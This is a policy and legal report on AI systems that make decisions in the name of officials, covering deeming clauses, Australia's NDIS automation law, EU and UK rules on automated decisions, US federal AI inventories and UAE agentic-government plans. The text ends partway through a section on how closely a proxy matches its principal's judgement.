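# AI Systems That Decide on Behalf of Officials and Managers: Delegation, Accumulated Error and Human Review

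## What it means for an AI system to decide in someone's place

Governments and firms have begun to let AI systems make decisions assigned to a particular person. A minister, agency head, caseworker or chief executive holds the power to decide and answers for the result, while software determines the result. Public agencies have computed taxes and pensions by machine for decades. Newer systems handle questions that once required a person to read a file and form a view.

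Suppose a man applies for a disability benefit. By statute, the head of the benefits agency decides such claims. The man uploads a form and two letters from his doctor, who writes that he can walk "200 metres on a good day". A program extracts the facts from the letters, compares them with the agency's criteria, records that he can walk 200 metres and refuses the claim. Overnight, a second program prints the refusal above the agency head's scanned signature and sends it out. The agency head has never heard of the man and no caseworker has opened his file, so nobody at the agency knows that the first program left out "on a good day".

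The agency head is the *principal* here, meaning the person or body in whose name a decision is made and who answers for it. In *delegation*, a principal lets another exercise a power but remains answerable for its use. Lawyers and economists call whoever receives the power an *agent*. Software engineers use the same word for a program that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. A program can stand in for an official without being an agent in the engineers' sense, since it may take no action beyond the decision itself. To avoid confusion, this report uses *AI proxy* for an AI system that makes, or in effect settles, a decision that belongs to a principal.

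"In effect settles" includes the common arrangement in which a person signs off on a system's decision without assessing it. If a clerk had clicked "confirm" on the man's refusal along with four hundred others that hour, the refusal would still have been an *unreviewed judgement*, meaning a proxy's decision that takes effect without any person having assessed its merits. Whether it also counts in law as the agency head's own decision is a separate question, which some legislatures have addressed through deeming clauses that treat a computer's decision as a named official's.

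### Why officials delegate, and what restrains the people they delegate to

Principals have little choice about delegating. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest US public health insurance schemes, processes 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). An administrator who spent one minute on each claim would need more than seven years of nonstop work to process one day's claims. An official's signature on a letter has therefore rarely meant that the official read the file, and it would be unfair to hold AI proxies to a standard that no minister ever met. They are better compared with the caseworkers who used to read the files, and with the checks that apply to caseworkers.

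An agency trains caseworkers before it lets them decide, and they learn to look for phrases like "on a good day". A supervisor samples their files and takes over the hard ones. Caseworkers also have to give written reasons, and it is hard to write "the claimant can walk 200 metres" with the letter open on the desk and overlook "on a good day" in the same sentence. When a new rule starts to produce absurd refusals, one of them complains at a meeting or quietly stops applying it. If these checks fail, the claimant can appeal to a person who had no part in the decision.

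These checks fail fairly often. Supervisors sign things they have not read, and officials use stock paragraphs in place of reasons. But the checks catch different kinds of mistakes, and a colleague's objection needs no budget or design, because it arises when a decision has to pass through a person who may be troubled by it. Some of the checks have counterparts when a proxy decides, but the objecting colleague has none unless someone builds one. An agency can test software before using it, and a language model can write out reasons, though these may not describe what actually led to the outcome. Claimants can still appeal, but the work of finding the error shifts to them.

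### Five kinds of proxy

The simplest kind of system is a coded rule, an if-then instruction that a programmer writes from the statute or the office manual. For example, a tax authority's program might add a fixed penalty to every return that arrives after the deadline. This report includes coded rules, though many people would not call them AI, because they stand between principal and citizen as more complex systems do, and because the programmer's reading of the law is applied to everyone.

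Statistical models can rank cases by how closely they resemble past ones. FedTech reports that the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs about 250 models daily to flag suspicious billing. The US tax service uses other models to choose which returns to audit. CMS has roughly 500 fraud investigators, and each would have to read 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day to cover them all. Investigators and lawyers instead spend hours on the cases that look riskiest. The rankings are officially only advice, but they largely determine which claims no investigator will ever look at, including fraudulent claims with low scores.

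A language model can apply instructions written in ordinary prose, without a programmer translating them into code. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity programmes. The article does not name the underlying technology, but comparing free text with a written policy is a typical use of language models. Such instructions leave many cases undecided. For example, an order against diversity programmes does not settle whether it covers a grant for rural midwives, and if nobody reads the output, the model's answer becomes the policy.

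Developers can also build a model to imitate a specific person, using her messages, speeches and past decisions, as some firms have tried with replicas of their chief executives. Unlike a model that follows a manual, this kind is supposed to answer as she would, even where the manual calls for a different answer.

The last kind is what engineers call an agent, a system that also carries out what it decides. Dubai Municipality announced in August 2026 that it was building one to issue permits for villas. The agent is meant to check submitted drawings against the building code and cut approval from days to minutes, according to *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026) by the technology firm Noqta. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) cites a system listed by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) whose name ends in "Automated Enforcement";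 the name suggests that the software detects unusual behaviour and then acts on it. With other kinds of system, a decision often takes effect only after a separate step, such as a payment run or a signature, where somebody may glance at the case, but an agent can remove that step.

### Advising, deciding subject to veto, deciding outright

The proxy's authority can vary under any of these designs, so the same score can be used to inform an auditor or to block a payment. One can distinguish the degrees of authority by what happens if the responsible person does nothing. When a proxy advises, nothing takes effect until the person acts. When it decides subject to veto, the decision takes effect unless the person stops it in time. When it decides outright, the decision takes effect before anyone can intervene, and the person can at most reverse it afterwards.

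The Cabinet AI Advisor in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an advising system. Its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and legislation, connect new topics to past Cabinet decisions and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). If a benefits agency held refusals for 24 hours so that a caseworker could stop any of them, the caseworker would have a veto. The refusal the man received was an outright decision, and so would be a villa permit that the Dubai agent issued by itself.

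These labels describe how an organisation has formally assigned the power to decide, which may differ from how that power is used. An AI system that is officially an adviser acts as a proxy if the minister adopts every recommendation without examining it. A system also acts as a proxy if people are allowed to veto its decisions but nobody has time to do so.

### How far governments have gone

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to "agentic AI" within two years. The purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change and how quickly they did so, which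 gives them a personal reason to delegate quickly.

Most steps since then have been organisational. In May the Cabinet put each minister in charge of a team in their own ministry, approved a first list of services and launched training for 80,000 employees, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Two days later the government launched its first agents, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them in modest terms, with the tax agent improving data verification and the customer service agent finding information for human staff. In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs set itself a higher target of 75 per cent, and its minister, Mohammad Al Gergawi, said that agentic AI "does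 not replace people", as WAM reported in *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership's vision* (2026).

In August officials extended the programme to strategy and policy work. WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) describes the core principle of this work as "human leads, AI enables". Al Bayan's longer Arabic article, *مسار العمل الحكومي الاستراتيجي" يعزز جاهزية تفعيل الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026), lists the principle first among the programme's guidelines but does not specify which decisions a human must lead or what leading requires. The Arabic name of the whole project translates more naturally as "assistive AI" than as "agentic AI", so the Arabic and English names suggest different amounts of delegation.

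On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also reviewed the rollout of Mira, an assistant through which the public will reach government services from March 2027. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the strategy's targets: the 50 per cent conversion, the training, at least 90 per cent of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure, at least 50 per cent less time for operations, and a 90 per cent improvement in the quality and accuracy of outputs, with no baseline given. None of these targets concerns how many decisions a person will examine. Two days later, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) described FedAI as a way to manage government processes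 "with little human intervention". That is compatible with human leadership if leading means setting goals and rules, but leadership in that sense would not ensure that anybody reads a given file.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, requires most federal agencies to list their AI "use cases" every year. The inventory it released on 14 April 2026 holds 3,611 of them. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026); the rest include plans and retired systems. The growth rate is uncertain because sources give different totals for 2024. Government Executive puts growth at 105 per cent, from a total of 1,757, while the total of 2,133 in FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* implies about 70 per cent. Part of the rise comes from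 broader reporting, since NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it began to include research uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report to the inventory.

More important, the inventory does not show how many of these uses decide anything. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field that agencies may have to fill in, and none covers how many decisions a system makes or informs, what share of them a person examines, or how often that person changes the outcome. An entry may be a drafting aid or a system that handles millions of claims. Agencies can also report routine uses collectively, including first drafts and summaries of long reports, although a summary may settle a matter for an official who reads nothing else.

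The closest figure to a count of deciding systems is the 445 entries, or 12.3 per cent, that agencies labelled "high-impact". The Biden administration required extra safeguards for uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The Trump administration narrowed the test to uses that are "the principal basis" for an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between the two years, including tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the federal personnel office applied similar reasoning to hiring, advising that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo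 attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era rules, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system is the principal basis for a decision when its job is to inform a human, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the system is part of the process at all. Her objection seems right, because to apply the test honestly an agency would need to know how often its staff depart from the system's output, and the inventory does not collect that information. The label also covers systems that may not decide anything, such as the VA's tool for summarising clinical data. The number of proxies in the US government could therefore be higher or lower than 445. Brookings also found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact entries lack some required information about safeguards,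 which makes the safeguards hard to judge.

### Three questions about any proxy

Whether a principal can reasonably let a proxy decide in his or her name depends first on the proxy's *fidelity*, which is how often it decides as the principal would have decided on the same facts after proper thought. An agency head who had read both of the man's letters might still have refused him, or might have asked the doctor how many good days there are in a month.

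A proxy that is usually right can still do a lot of damage when it decides many cases. The VA, which uses software to help prepare disability claims, reported 94 per cent accuracy on individual issues but only 83 per cent on whole claims, according to FedTech. Those figures cover the agency's staff and software together. If a typical claim raised three issues and the errors were independent, 94 per cent accuracy on each issue would produce 83 per cent accuracy on whole claims.

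It also matters who would notice a mistake. At the benefits agency, the principal sees totals, and the caseworkers see only the files the system sends them. The man who received the refusal letter is the only person with both a reason and an opportunity to find the mistake, provided the letter identifies the sentence the program relied on.

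## How the law lets a machine's decision count as an official's

The man who lost his disability claim has a letter with the agency head's signature on it. If he went to court, the judge might first have to settle whether the agency head had decided anything. English judges answered that question during the Second World War for letters that an official writes and a minister never sees. The question arises again when software makes the decision. Some legislatures attribute the program's decision to a named official, while others require a person to take part.

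### An official's act as the minister's own

British wartime regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition buildings. An assistant secretary in the ministry signed a notice requisitioning a food factory owned by Carltona Ltd, and the company objected that the Commissioners themselves had never considered its case. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected the objection. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. Lawyers distinguish this from delegation in the strict sense because the minister still holds the power.

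Lord Greene also relied on the minister's duty to answer to Parliament. A minister who gave an important matter to an official too junior to handle it competently would have to answer for that choice. The principle does not apply where Parliament requires a minister to decide in person. In *R v Adams* (2020) the UK Supreme Court quashed Adams's two convictions for attempted escape because a minister had not personally considered the order to intern him.

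Two arguments support extending *Carltona* to software. The argument from volume is stronger now than it was in 1943, and a minister can choose a program carefully or carelessly, just as he can choose a clerk. But when a program refuses a claim, it is unclear whether anyone has considered it. *Carltona* does not help answer that question, because the assistant secretary had considered the factory and the court only had to decide whose decision it was.

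### When nobody made up their mind

An Australian court faced this problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office wrote to him that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid. The office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. An officer had typed some details into a system that produced template letters and had not read the letter before it went out.

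The Full Federal Court ruled against him by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had concluded that the office should waive the interest, so there was no decision. Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that automated systems were already making complex decisions without human mental processes, and argued that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt.

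In this case, the requirement of human thought let the agency disown a letter sent in its own name, although such a requirement sounds like a protection for citizens. The same reasoning could leave the disability claimant with no refusal to appeal, because nobody would yet have decided the claim. The case does not make every automated decision void, because the letter departed from what the officer had meant to do and the tax office had not set up the system to decide anything. Still, an agency that issues thousands of automated decisions a day would not want their validity to depend on those two facts.

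### How a deeming clause is built

A deeming clause avoids the problem by attributing the computer's decision to a named official. A typical example is section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act, which Parliament added through a 2001 bill. It lets the Secretary, the head of the department, arrange for computer programs to be used for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. Any decision the program makes "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". The clause does not distinguish between calculating a payment and weighing someone's circumstances.

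Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 federal Acts with provisions that let a machine's decision count as an official's, in fields including migration, citizenship, customs, patents and health. They read the parliamentary debates and found that most of the amendments had passed with little or no discussion, often inside large bills about something else. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 such provisions in 2024.

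The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, publishes advice for agencies that want a deeming clause. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), a system that makes an administrative decision needs express authority in legislation. The note also counts recommending a decision and summarising a file as automated decision-making, but does not attach the same requirement to them. An agency can therefore let a program's summaries determine the outcome of cases without asking Parliament for a deeming clause.

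If the agency does need a clause, the legislation must specify who may arrange for the system's use. This will be someone senior, such as a minister, a department's Secretary or a chief executive. The legislation usually also specifies who controls the system, which can be a different person. Under Australia's child support law, for instance, the departmental Secretary arranges for the programs' use and the Child Support Registrar controls them.

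The clause must then name a principal. The note requires the principal to be a natural person, identified by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility for the decision, but it also accepts an agency with its own legal personality. In the child support law, the principal is the Registrar. The drafter next lists the provisions under which the system may act and considers excluding some functions, such as reviewing other decisions.

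Under the safeguards in the 2025 note, agencies should tell people when an automated system has decided their case, and should publish which decisions a system may make and how they check its quality. The person who arranges for the system should take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions are ones a human could validly have made. That person should also be able to replace a wrong decision with the "correct or preferable" one. This phrase comes from Australian administrative law and covers errors of judgement as well as errors of fact. The note also advised agencies to consider whether the power to replace decisions should come with a duty to consider using it when someone asks.

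The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), updated on 5 March, no longer includes most of this detail. It keeps the need for express authority and a named person, but refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the safeguards that currently apply. The note was never binding, but a member of parliament could have checked a new bill against the longer version, and the shorter one gives them little to check against.

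### Automating judgement in Australia's disability scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 774,000 Australians. A bill introduced on 14 May 2026 proposed to let the scheme's agency automate "evaluative determinations" as well as calculations. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and it received Royal Assent the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) lists it as in force. The automation provisions were to begin on 27 August, the seventh day after assent, under the timetable in the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), which describes the bill as introduced.

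An evaluative determination means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The reference to a state of mind is directly relevant to *Pintarich*. Many statutory powers depend on an official being "satisfied" of something, and the Act allows a program to replace that mental step. Anything the program does under an approved arrangement counts, for all purposes, as the act of the agency's chief executive officer (CEO).

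The government's main argument for automation is volume. The agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, many already with the help of computers, and cannot process them by hand, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The Act itself allows automation under only four provisions. Three cover claims, payments and maximum prices, and the fourth covers the grouping of supports in older plans. The minister can add others through an instrument that Parliament can veto. The department is considering adding age and residency checks, and expects computers to at least assist with planning decisions.

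Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the CEO has to issue a "standard operating procedure instrument", a decision tree that lists circumstances and gives each a fixed answer, yes or no. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to detect, and each answer must match what the CEO would decide. Any case outside the list goes to a person. The memorandum gives the example of approving cheap equipment that appears on a pre-approved list and fits someone's existing plan. On this account, the program never exercises judgement, because the CEO has already done so for a class of easy cases.

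That works well for a late claim or an overspent budget, but less well when an unlisted fact would have changed an official's mind. Administrative law forbids officials to "fetter" a discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions. An instrument that fixes how a determination must always go is safe only if nothing outside the tree could matter. "Can walk 200 metres" is an objective circumstance that a program can find in a doctor's letter. But if nobody included "on a good day" in the tree, the man's case would look easy, and nothing would prompt the program to send it to a person.

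The most detailed criticism came from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, argued that, to their knowledge, no Australian law had ever expressly authorised the automation of discretionary decisions. Older clauses such as section 6A were broad enough to cover discretion, so only the express wording is new. The institute also objected that Parliament cannot veto the CEO's instrument, and that the minister's power to add provisions could in theory lead to the whole scheme being automated. Where an added provision involves judgement, the minister need only be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". The institute wanted a general ban on automating discretion, with an exception for decisions that clearly benefit the person. People with Disability Australia's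 *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) went further and proposed an amendment to prohibit automated decision-making.

Brennan and her co-authors also objected to how errors are corrected. Only the CEO can replace a program's decision, and the CEO cannot delegate that power, so a caseworker who spots a mistake cannot use the power to correct it. Nothing obliges the CEO to consider a request either. At 660,000 claims a day, the CEO would receive 66 requests daily if one claimant in ten thousand asked. In their own guidance, the drafters had told agencies to consider whether such a power should come with a duty to consider using it. The memorandum instead directs people who suspect a data or system error to the agency's complaints process.

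The critics' claim that the law removes internal review seems weaker. Santow and Sacher made it in an article that UTS (2026) published in June. An existing rule stops decision-makers from personally reviewing decisions they were involved in, and the CEO counts as the maker of every automated decision. But the memorandum cites a subsection that lifts that bar for the CEO when the decision is automated, and it states that ordinary rights to a fresh review of the merits continue. A narrower problem is that automating a step does not create a right to such a review where the law gives none, so a person may be able to contest the final decision but not the automated assessment that contributed to it.

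The CEO must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the CEO could validly do, for example by testing it or commissioning audits. But the program's decisions remain valid even if the CEO fails to take those steps, or if someone isn't told that a computer decided their case. The government's reason is that doubt about thousands of daily payments would disrupt people's support. That is a fair concern, and courts can still strike down a decision on other grounds. The annual report must describe the kinds of decision that the CEO found wrong or replaced, but it does not have to give the review rate. Without that rate, nobody outside the agency will be able to tell whether a low number of corrections is due to accurate decisions or a lack of checking.

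The government made one notable concession on automation in its amendments of 1 July, which require the CEO to publish certain automation arrangements seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The amendments also commit the government to an independent review in 2029, which must examine the law's effect on rights of appeal. The last round of changes, summarised in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), added protections on fraud, debt and round-the-clock care but none on automation.

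### Proposals for one Australian standard

Each of these clauses sets its own terms. In July 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a consistent legal framework. Officials consulted on one in late 2024, and the 2025 drafting note described legislation under way with standard provisions that any Act could adopt. The 2026 version of the note no longer mentions that legislation.

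iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, one of five AI safety priorities. The announcement gave fair and accurate decisions as the aim but included no draft rules. The article also reports that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none published a policy on how they used the technology.

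Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would set a mandatory standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, and people would have a right to a fast review. For high-risk decisions, a human would have to oversee the system and be able to override it. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support, so its main effect may be to provide a benchmark for the Attorney-General's eventual draft.

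### Rules that require a person

In European law, by contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions made with the person's explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to clarify when automated decisions are lawful.

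The exception for national law leaves room for something like a deeming clause, but a legislature can choose a narrower rule. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated administrative acts only where a legal provision permits them and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A German agency could not rely on this rule to automate an evaluative determination like those in Australia.

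In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly closed a loophole created by the word "solely". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score, and the company gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied the score. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores.

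The judges worried that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, the applicant would have rights against the bank, which could not explain the score, but not against the company that could. Under their ruling, whether a score is a decision depends on how the bank uses it in practice, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and a piece of evidence at another.

Britain has moved towards allowing automated decisions and defining when a decision no longer counts as automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules came into force in February 2026. Organisations can now use machines more freely to make significant decisions, provided they tell the people concerned, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a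 British agency could not process letters from the man's doctor as freely as an ordinary credit application.

Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Information Commissioner's Office had already described what human involvement should look like in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers should check each recommendation instead of applying it routinely, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. They should also weigh all the available data and any factors the system left out.

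The Secretary of State could undo some of this by making regulations under the Act that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. The regulations could rule out token sign-offs, but they could also deem a person to have been meaningfully involved, much as the Australian clauses deem a person to have decided.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many used to assess eligibility for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable them to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But for most systems, the article does not require anyone to examine a given decision before it takes effect. The main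 exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where in most circumstances two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for systems used in areas such as benefits and policing were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

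### How a nominal reviewer takes a system outside a rule

The clerk who clicks "confirm" on four hundred refusals an hour has nine seconds for each. If her click counts as human involvement, the claimant loses the rights that apply to solely automated decisions. An agency can therefore owe claimants less if it hires someone to click than if it openly lets the program decide, even though the refusals are the same.

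The test in British law is whether her involvement was meaningful, and in the SCHUFA judgment it is how strongly the outcome depends on the score. Both tests require facts about her work, such as how long she spends on a file and how often she departs from the recommendation. Experiments covered in a later section suggest that a reviewer's presence alone is poor evidence of independent judgement. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems on its high-risk list that do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so an agency could not exempt a fraud score for benefit claimants simply by calling it preparatory.

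The clearest current dispute is in the United States, over the label "high-impact". The White House budget office's memorandum of April 2025 reserves this label for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must assess the impact of such systems, train staff and give affected people a way to appeal, though their chief AI officers can waive any of these requirements. Because the wording is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", a decision can have more than one, so a human's contribution does not by itself rule out the AI's output as a principal basis.

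*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has nevertheless cited human involvement to declare several tools not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that they are. DHS's reason was that it did not fully rely on the tools' output when making decisions. Full reliance is a much higher bar than the memorandum sets, since an agency can rely mainly on a tool's output without relying on it fully.

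One of the tools is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software detects objects, assesses whether they are likely to be people and alerts border agents. DHS said it left the tower out because the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to ...". Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the entire border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

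Part of her argument is too broad. She contends that nobody can judge independently of an AI's output after seeing it, but if any influence were enough, a search engine would be high-impact whenever an official used one. Her point about selection is harder to answer. An agent who follows an alert can see whether a person is there and decide what to do, but he cannot check the places for which no alert came. DHS could still say that sending out a patrol is not a decision with a significant effect, and that any arrest depends on what the agent finds on arrival. The dispute is then about whether the relevant decision is the dispatch or the arrest, which the word "human" in the agency's explanation does not settle. Figures on how often agents ignore alerts, or go out without one, would show how much patrols depend on the tower's alerts, but not whether a patrol's arrival is significant enough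 to count.

### Deciding when delegation is acceptable

The rules so far mostly settle who answers for a decision and whether a person must take part. They give less guidance on whether a principal should delegate a particular decision at all. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for an answer in American administrative law. He writes about decisions on how to govern AI, such as setting the threshold at which a company must test a model for danger, but he starts from a more general problem. Legislatures give power to expert agencies that know more than they do and may drift from the purpose they were given. A principal who relies on an AI proxy can be in the same position as the legislature.

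American courts require Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to authorize the agency very clearly before it can decide questions of major importance. Caputo infers that people should delegate to AI only for specific and limited purposes, and should perhaps keep some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, in human hands. The four provisions listed in Australia's NDIS Act meet that standard fairly well, because the instrument has to spell out each circumstance and its outcome. The minister's power to add any further provision that seems "appropriate" meets it poorly, because that word gives almost no guidance on where to stop.

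Caputo also draws on the procedures that let judges supervise experts whose work they cannot fully assess. A court may be unable to tell whether an agency's pollution limit is correct, but it can check that the agency considered the whole record and gave reasons. Agencies must also let affected people comment before making a rule, partly because those people know things that officials do not. Australia's requirement to give seven days' notice of a decision tree is much weaker, because it does not oblige the CEO to invite comments or respond to them. If asked, someone with a fluctuating condition might well have pointed out that walking distance varies from day to day.

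Caputo thinks delegation can be desirable, not just necessary. Congress would have to rebuild itself to do everything its agencies do, and it would then be a worse legislature. He thinks an AI might also reasonably do the research behind a safety threshold while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. He calls the analysis preliminary, and it gives no rule for sorting decisions. The accountable person also still faces the clerk's problem, since accepting a threshold can become as routine as confirming a refusal.

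The comparison is weakest on reasons. American courts insist on the agency's actual grounds for acting and reject justifications invented afterwards. They can do this because agencies keep records and employ people who remember the discussion. A language model's written reasons have no such backing. Caputo suggests that inspecting a model's internal workings or monitoring its step-by-step reasoning could eventually give a better guarantee than courts get from human agencies. Until such techniques can show that a stated reason was the real one, a principal who asks a proxy for reasons still needs someone to check them against the file.

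## How a person's judgement is put into a proxy, and how well it matches

The program that refused the man's disability claim treated "200 metres on a good day" as "200 metres". That was an error only if the agency head would have given some weight to "on a good day". She could have conveyed her view by writing a rule about conditions that vary, supplying past decisions for a model to learn from, or explaining in ordinary prose how to handle such claims. Engineers could also have built a model to imitate her, but each of these methods loses part of what she knows.

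### Rules, past decisions, instructions and imitation

A written rule is designed for the cases its author thought of, but it also decides others. "Refuse anyone who can walk 200 metres" gives a definite answer about a man who manages that distance only twice a week. Economists regard nearly all contracts as "incomplete", meaning that they do not provide for everything that might happen, so it matters a great deal who decides what the text leaves open. A caseworker who notices that a rule fits a claim badly can ask her supervisor, but a program applies the rule unless someone has already written an exception. One large advantage of written rules is that a claimant's lawyer can read them and work out how they will affect her client.

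Past decisions can contain knowledge that nobody has put into words. A caseworker might be unable to say how much "on a good day" should count, but a model could learn from thousands of files that claims containing the phrase usually succeed. It would also learn the office's mistakes. If half the caseworkers only skimmed the doctors' letters, the model learns from their decisions too. If the files contain first decisions without the results of appeals, it learns from refusals that a tribunal later overturned. And if the agency has mostly dealt with back injuries, the model has few examples of an illness that comes and goes.

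Instructions in plain language are closest to how the agency head would brief a new caseworker. She might write "be fair to people whose condition varies, but watch for exaggeration". That does not settle which goal takes priority when a letter is ambiguous. A new caseworker would learn this from colleagues over several months. A language model resolves the conflict at once, using tendencies it acquired in training. The company that built the model had far more influence on those tendencies than the agency did.

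Training a proxy to imitate a person is supposed to make such instructions unnecessary. Meta is reportedly building an animated AI version of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The company is training it on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy so that employees might feel more connected to him, according to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the project is at an early stage and that Zuckerberg is testing the character himself. Meta is separately building a "CEO agent" that helps him find information.

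Meta is reportedly working on an AI replica of Mark Zuckerberg that "could offer conversation and feedback to employees", according to an insider whom Tom's Hardware quotes by way of the Financial Times. The Tom's Hardware article, *Mark Zuckerberg reportedly working on AI clone of himself*, suggests that Meta may sometimes delegate its top job to the replica, but the reports don't describe it making decisions. Feedback can still settle a matter, for instance if an engineer drops a proposal because the replica criticised it. A slant in the replica could also affect many teams at once in a company of 79,000 people.

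A leader's public statements are also an incomplete record of his judgement. He makes them to explain decisions to investors and staff, and they seldom include the options he nearly chose or the reasons he preferred not to give. Zuckerberg's own testing should help, since he can reject answers he would never have given, but it covers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask.

### Agreement with the record and agreement with the person

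Fidelity is how closely a proxy's decisions match those its principal would have made after proper thought. It is hard to measure because an agency's files show what people actually decided, including when they were tired or in a hurry.

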